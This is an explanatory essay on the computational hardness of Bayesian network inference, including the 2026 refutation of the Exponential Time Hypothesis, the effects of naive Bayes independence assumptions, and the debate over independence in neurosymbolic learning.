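The same construction shows that inference is a counting problem. Of the eight ways to assign true or false to x, y and z, six make the formula true, so the final variable has a 6/8 probability of being true. With n variables, multiplying this probability by 2^n gives the number of solutions. Roth (1996), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, used this to show that inference can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. If every clause has two variables and none is negated, making all the variables true solves the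 formula. But counting all the solutions is as hard as any problem in #P, the counting counterpart of NP. For most of the restricted kinds of formula Roth studied, even estimating the number of solutions is intractable.

Kwisthout and Bodlaender (2009) note in *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* that deciding whether a probability exceeds a given value is complete for PP, a class that includes NP and is probably larger.

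Approximating a probability is also hard in general. If an estimate must be within, say, 10% of the true probability, it has to be zero exactly when the true value is zero, so it would settle whether a formula has a solution. An error of a few percentage points is easy to achieve when there is no evidence, because 10,000 random trials usually give a probability to within about one percentage point, whatever the size of the network. But Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard*, proved that even this becomes hard once the program has to take evidence into account.

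A program that could always estimate a conditional probability with an error of less than 0.5 could also solve 3-SAT. Given the network for a 3-SAT formula, the program estimates the probability that x is true, using "all the clauses are true" as the evidence. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above zero, so if the formula has any solution, it has one in which x is true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the true probability is below one, so if there is any solution, there is one in which x is false. The program fixes x at the indicated value and repeats the process for each remaining variable. It then checks whether the chosen values satisfy the formula. If they don't, the formula has no solution.

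Dagum and Luby extended the result to methods that use random numbers, including likelihood weighting. These methods work poorly when the evidence is very improbable, because a few trials may then have nearly all of the weight.

All these theorems are about the worst case. They don't imply that any particular medical network is hard, and MUNIN was not hard. They also don't show that logic would have been a safer choice for an expert system, because 3-SAT is itself a problem in logic.

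### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not rule out methods that work well on some kinds of network with a large treewidth. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) argued that an algorithm that depends only on the shape of the graph, and accepts any probabilities in the tables, can be efficient only on networks whose treewidth stays below a fixed limit. Their proof relied on Dániel Marx's earlier result that another problem defined on graphs is hard whenever the treewidth can grow without limit.

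The theorem assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and it is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published algorithms, found by AI models, that refute it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Leaving aside less important factors, the algorithm takes

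2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, where O stands for some constant multiple. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, but it shrinks very slowly.

The claim that efficient inference requires bounded treewidth has therefore lost its support. It may still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. Bounded treewidth is still sufficient for efficient exact inference, because that result never depended on the hypothesis.

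Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that counts the solutions, and OpenAI's algorithm does so too. These algorithms also refute the counting version of the hypothesis, which could have survived because counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. In the networks from Cooper's proof, calculating the final probability means counting solutions, so the new algorithms can do it in less than exponential time.

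They may not help with other networks. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the gain disappears if translating a problem of size n into 3-SAT requires about n log n variables. A Bayesian network with finely specified probabilities could have this problem, because the translation needs extra yes/no variables to represent each probability precisely.

Some results that relied on the hypothesis can be restated. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (2026) had shown that a faster method for a certain problem would give a 3-SAT algorithm that violated the hypothesis. Such an algorithm would no longer be a contradiction, but it would be faster than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so the result still suggests that the first problem is hard. The treewidth theorem would regain some support if someone could show the same for its proof.

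Other evidence that inference is hard doesn't depend on the hypothesis. In *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022) proved that inference is among the hardest problems in two new complexity classes, one of which measures difficulty by the number of variables. The theorems of Cooper, Roth, and Dagum and Luby also still hold. A method that is fast on every network would still prove that P = NP, which was an open question on December 3, 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Unless P = NP, the time inference takes also can't in general be bounded by a fixed power of the treewidth and the network's size. The treewidth is always smaller than the number of variables, so such a bound would make inference fast on every network.

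### What is within reach

The refutation has no practical effect on diagnosis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula. Fortnow predicts, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard technique for solving these formulas in practice. That technique searches for a solution and, whenever it reaches a contradiction, records a new clause to avoid repeating the mistake. Some exact inference programs translate the network into a formula, give each solution a weight, and then use a similar search. They can do well on networks with a large treewidth if many of the probabilities are 0 or 1.

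For networks without such shortcuts, treewidth is still a good guide to what is feasible. These are rough times for summing out 1,000 yes/no variables at a billion steps a second:

| Treewidth | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4 microseconds |
| 10 | 2 million | 2 milliseconds |
| 20 | 2 billion | 2 seconds |
| 30 | 2 trillion | 36 minutes |
| 40 | 2 × 10^15 | 25 days |
| 60 | 2 × 10^21 | 73,000 years |

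Memory can run out sooner than time. At a treewidth of 40, the largest table holds about a trillion numbers, or roughly nine terabytes.

In 1991, a Macintosh IIci could use quickscore on nine positive findings in a minute. A machine a million times as fast could handle about 29 in a minute and 39 in about 17 hours. Charniak's typical patient had fifty or sixty findings. If all were positive, the faster machine would take four years for fifty and about 4,000 years for sixty, so a program like QMR-DT would still need a better exact method or an approximation.

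## When does a false independence assumption do harm?

Simple Bayes is fast, so it is tempting when exact inference in a network would take too long. The harm done by its false independence assumption depends on how people use the answer. Inflated probabilities often leave the leading hypothesis unchanged, as with the early diagnostic programs, but they can mislead anyone whose next decision depends on how large the probabilities are.

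### Counting one finding twice

Suppose a hypothesis starts with even odds, and a finding has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 3, which is a probability of 75%. If the program also receives a copy of the finding and treats it as independent, it multiplies by 3 again, which gives odds of 9 and a probability of 90%. This probability is too high, but it is still on the correct side of 50%.

Then a contrary finding arrives with a likelihood ratio of 1/5. This one really is conditionally independent of the first.

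| Evidence | Correct odds | Correct probability | Odds with the copy | Probability with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First finding | 3 | 75% | 9 | 90% |
| First and contrary findings | 3/5 | 37.5% | 9/5 | 64% |

The hypothesis is now probably false, but the program still favours it. This reversal happens only when the contrary finding outweighs the first finding counted once but not counted twice, which requires a ratio between 1/9 and 1/3. With a ratio of 1/2, the correct probability is 60% and the program's is 82%. With a ratio of 1/10, they are 23% and 47%. In both of these cases, the program's figure is on the same side of 50% as the correct one.

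The range of harmless errors shifts if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose treating a healthy patient does four times as much damage as failing to treat an ill one. A doctor should then treat only if the probability of illness is above 80%. The first finding and its copy are now enough to cause a mistake, because the program reports 90% when the correct figure is 75%.

### When simple Bayes chooses correctly

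Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, used the same kind of example to show how much dependence simple Bayes can tolerate. They took two equally common classes, a finding A with an exact copy, and an independent finding C. Let p be the probability of the first class given A alone, and q its probability given C alone. The correct rule is to choose the first class if

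q > 1 − p,

but simple Bayes, which counts A twice, chooses it if

q > (1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²].

If p is 75%, the rules disagree only when q is between 10% and 25%, as it is for the contrary finding above (1/6, or about 17%). If all pairs of p and q were equally likely, the rules would disagree about 10% of the time. Even with unlimited copies of A, they would disagree only 25% of the time.

With two classes, simple Bayes makes the best possible choice whenever it gives the higher probability to the class that really is more probable. If a class has a true probability of 51% and the program gives it 99%, the choice is still right. Domingos and Pazzani calculated that simple Bayes makes the best choice in half the volume of the space of possible values, whereas its probabilities are correct only along a line through that space. Choosing correctly is therefore a much weaker requirement than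 giving the right probability. The half is not evidence of accuracy, since a coin toss would also pick the more probable class half the time.

For some problems, simple Bayes always chooses correctly even though the attributes are dependent. Suppose a case belongs to a class only if two yes/no attributes are both true, and all four combinations are equally common. Outside the class the attributes are dependent, because they are never both true. For a case with both attributes, simple Bayes gives a 75% probability of belonging to the class, when the true probability is 100%. It correctly gives every other case a probability of zero. Domingos and Pazzani proved that, if all combinations are equally common, simple Bayes also makes no wrong choices when more attributes are joined by "and", or when attributes are joined by "or".

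Simple Bayes fails if the class consists of cases where exactly one of two attributes is true, because neither attribute alone is evidence for or against the class. In a test with six irrelevant attributes added, simple Bayes was right only 46% of the time. Merging the two relevant attributes into one with four values raised its accuracy to 100%.

### The experiments of 1997 and later results

Domingos and Pazzani also compared simple Bayes with three more sophisticated learning programs on 28 public data sets. They trained each program on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest, 20 times per data set.

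| Method | Average accuracy | Data sets where simple Bayes did better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 79.1% | – |
| C4.5 (decision trees) | 77.2% | 19 / 9 |
| PEBLS (comparison with stored examples) | 77.6% | 16 / 11 |
| CN2 (rules) | 76.2% | 20 / 8 |

Domingos and Pazzani printed a measure of dependence between pairs of attributes for 25 of these data sets, and 21 of them had at least one clearly dependent pair. But the average dependence explained no more than 4% of the variation in how simple Bayes compared with each of the other programs. Simple Bayes beat C4.5 by 13 percentage points on labour negotiations, which had the second-highest average dependence, and lost to it by 11 on chess endgames, which had the lowest. The measure covered only pairs, so it could have missed dependences among three or more attributes.

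Sample size explains some of simple Bayes's success. The method estimates few numbers, so chance variation in a small sample affects it less. In simulations with classes defined by logical rules, it was more accurate than C4.5 with up to 1,000 examples, even though with unlimited examples C4.5 would have made no errors and simple Bayes would still have been wrong about a third of the time.

Removing the largest dependence was not always the best way to improve simple Bayes. In one artificial problem with six attributes, simple Bayes was right 92.8% of the time. Merging the two most dependent attributes lowered its accuracy to 90.1%, while merging the two least dependent raised it to 96.9%.

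Hand and Yu (2001), in *Idiot's Bayes*, reviewed the practical evidence and theoretical explanations for what they called the "folklore" that simple Bayes often beats sophisticated rules. That reputation dates from a time when competing methods were less accurate. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, have since overtaken simple Bayes.

Later work also confirmed that simple Bayes pushes probabilities too close to 0 and 1 (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005, *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*). Bennett, in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates*, found that its probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as the documents it classifies get longer, even though additional words do not always add information. For example, a hundred words with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would multiply the odds by almost 14,000. If every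 ten of these words carried only as much information as one, the correct factor would be 2.6.

A common remedy is calibration, which adjusts the stated probabilities to match how often the program is right. One method, binning, sorts cases into groups by their scores and replaces each score with the actual frequency in its group. Zadrozny and Elkan found in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers* that binning significantly improved simple Bayes's probabilities. Other methods fit a curve, which can go wrong if the curve has the wrong shape. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) showed in *Beta calibration* that the widely used logistic curve can make simple Bayes's probabilities worse.

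Calibration with a rising curve can correct overconfidence but not a wrong ranking, because it never moves a lower score above a higher one. In the double-counting example, the hypothesis with a copied finding and a contrary finding scores 64%, while a similar hypothesis with no evidence scores 50%. The correct figures are 37.5% and 50%, so the first hypothesis should rank below the second.

### Dependence that makes evidence stronger

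Dependence doesn't always mean that a program has counted something twice. For two findings, compare how often they occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Call this ratio k1 among cases where the hypothesis is true and k2 among cases where it is false. The correct likelihood ratio for the pair is

L1 × L2 × k1 / k2.

In the second imaginary town, fever and cough occur together among the ill exactly as often as independence implies, but among the well they occur together five times as often as it implies. The correct ratio is therefore 4 × 3 × 1/5, or 2.4, instead of 12.

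If k1 and k2 are equal, the error disappears for a patient with both symptoms. Suppose the totals for each symptom in the first town stay the same, but the number of people with both rises from 48 to 60 among the ill and from 36 to 45 among the well. The symptoms are now dependent in both groups, but 60 of the 105 people with both are ill, still 57%. For a patient with fever alone, simple Bayes would be wrong, giving 18% instead of 13%. If k1 is larger than k2, the pair of symptoms is stronger evidence of illness than independence implies.

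The same can happen with witnesses who confer. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, consider two experts, each wrong 20% of the time, who report on a claim with a prior probability of 50%. The experts either work separately, or the first reads the second's report before writing their own. Pilditch and colleagues assume that reading the report lowers the first expert's error rate to 10% if the second expert is right and raises it to 40% if the second is wrong.

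| Reports known | Probability if separate | Probability if the first expert read the second report |
|---|---|---|
| First expert says the claim is true | 80% | 84% |
| First says true, second says false | 50% | 60% |
| Both say true | 94% | 90% |

Only the last row fits the usual idea that dependent reports are worth less. In the middle row, if the claim is true, the second expert wrongly denies it 20% of the time, and the first expert resists the mistake in 60% of those cases, which makes 12%. If the claim is false, the second expert correctly denies it 80% of the time, and the first wrongly disagrees in 10% of those cases, which makes 8%, so the odds that the claim is true are 12 to 8, a probability of 60%. The first expert's report counts for more because they knew the second expert's opinion and still disagreed. These figures depend on how reading another report changes the error rate,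 which Pilditch and colleagues describe as an open question.

They also asked 200 people to estimate that change for two experts investigating a plane crash, and then to say which version better supported the sabotage theory. When the experts disagreed, only 36% of participants chose the answer that followed from their own estimates, about the same as if they had guessed among the three options. Most people preferred independent reports even where dependence should have helped.

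Using one instrument repeatedly can also provide stronger evidence than using two separate instruments. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) discuss this result by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. If nobody knows whether an instrument works, a second positive reading from it makes it less likely that the first was random noise.

As an invented example, suppose an instrument either works perfectly or gives a positive reading at random 20% of the time, and the claim being tested has even prior odds. If the chance that an instrument works is 20%, two positive readings from the same instrument make the claim 88% probable, while one positive reading from each of two instruments makes it 84% probable. If the chance is 60%, the figures are 97.5% for the same instrument and 98.6% for separate ones. A program that wrongly treated readings from the same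 instrument as conditionally independent would give the claim too low a probability in the first case and too high a probability in the second.

### The dispute over neural networks and logical rules

Independence assumptions have caused a new dispute about neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules. The network recognises things in an image or a text, and the system uses the rules to draw conclusions from them. Many of these systems treat the network's outputs as conditionally independent given the input. The network then needs one output for each yes/no fact instead of one for each combination of facts, and the reasoning is faster.

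*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) criticises the independence assumption with the example of a traffic light. A network estimates the probability r that the red light is on and the probability g that the green light is on. A rule forbids both lights from being on at once, but allows red only, green only, or neither. Training penalises the network for any probability it gives to the forbidden combination. If the outputs are independent, this probability is r × g, which is zero only if r or g is zero.

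Suppose the input gives good reason to believe that exactly one light is on, but doesn't show which. If the network sets r and g to 50%, it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%, including the forbidden one. It can satisfy the rule only by setting r or g to 0. A network with a separate output for each combination could instead give 50% to "red only" and 50% to "green only".

In simulations, networks with independent outputs learned to treat one of the lights as certainly off, as the theory predicts. Networks with four outputs learned a wider range of probability distributions but also tended towards certainty, so removing the independence assumption did not by itself produce well-judged uncertainty.

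Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attribute the problem to the training instead, because the 2024 analysis had used only examples that obeyed the rule. They represented the lights with pictures of handwritten digits, 1 for on and 0 for off. They labelled each pair by whether it obeyed the rule, but did not label the digits themselves. When the training included pairs that broke the rule, two networks with independent outputs learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly. Without those pairs, the networks classified both lights as off every time, even when both were on. A single network with four outputs did worse than the independent ones, because it tended to assign all the permitted pairs to the same combination.

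They also deny that independence limits what these systems can express. In a sufficiently powerful programming language, a program can create dependent events from independent ones. For instance, it could toss an imaginary coin and turn on the red light for heads or the green light for tails.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that this requires adding events to the program, which researchers generally don't do when they test systems on standard problems. They also argue that the digit experiment was too easy. A pair breaks the traffic-light rule only if both digits are 1, so knowing that a pair breaks the rule is enough to identify its digits.

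Van Krieken and colleagues used a more ambiguous rule in their own experiment. The system learns only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all these answers right, so the examples can't show which reading is correct. They call such a mistake a reasoning shortcut. All 20 networks with independent outputs solved the task, but 11 had learned the swapped reading and gave it high probability.

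The team also tried networks without the independence assumption and a different training method that favours equal probabilities for all combinations that fit the answer. The table's last column gives the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy on the digits.

| Network | Training | Digits right, traffic-light task | Confidence gap, different-digits task |
|---|---|---|---|
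| Independent outputs | usual | 99.9% | 55 points |
| One output per combination | equal probabilities | 76% | 7 points |
| Second digit depends on the first | usual | 99.9% | 55 points |
| Second digit depends on the first | equal probabilities | 89% | 10 points |

Only networks without the independence assumption, trained with the new method, could solve the different-digits task and still represent uncertainty about the digits. But when trained this way, they got only 76% and 89% of the traffic-light digits right, so no combination of network and training method was best at both tasks.

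The two sets of experiments are compatible. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires showed that networks with independent outputs can find the right answer when the examples determine it. But if the examples fit two readings that differ in several facts at once, these networks generally cannot represent uncertainty about which is correct, so the claim that independence is "not an issue" is too strong.

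In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe how a shortcut could become dangerous. A driving system might learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since it must stop for both. If engineers then reused the network in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to cross red lights, the vehicle might not stop for pedestrians.

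Later publications have largely accepted the limitation. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) both cite the 2025 result as showing that assuming independence hinders awareness of shortcuts. New systems still make the assumption, including the one in *DPNL* (2026), published in October. A month later, Marra and colleagues called the assumption "a modelling choice" and listed the belief that these systems *must* make it as a common misconception.

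One alternative is to average several networks that each have independent outputs. For the traffic light, two are enough if one assigns probability 1 to "red only" and the other assigns probability 1 to "green only". But van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2024 that the number of networks needed to represent every possible state of uncertainty can grow exponentially with the number of facts.
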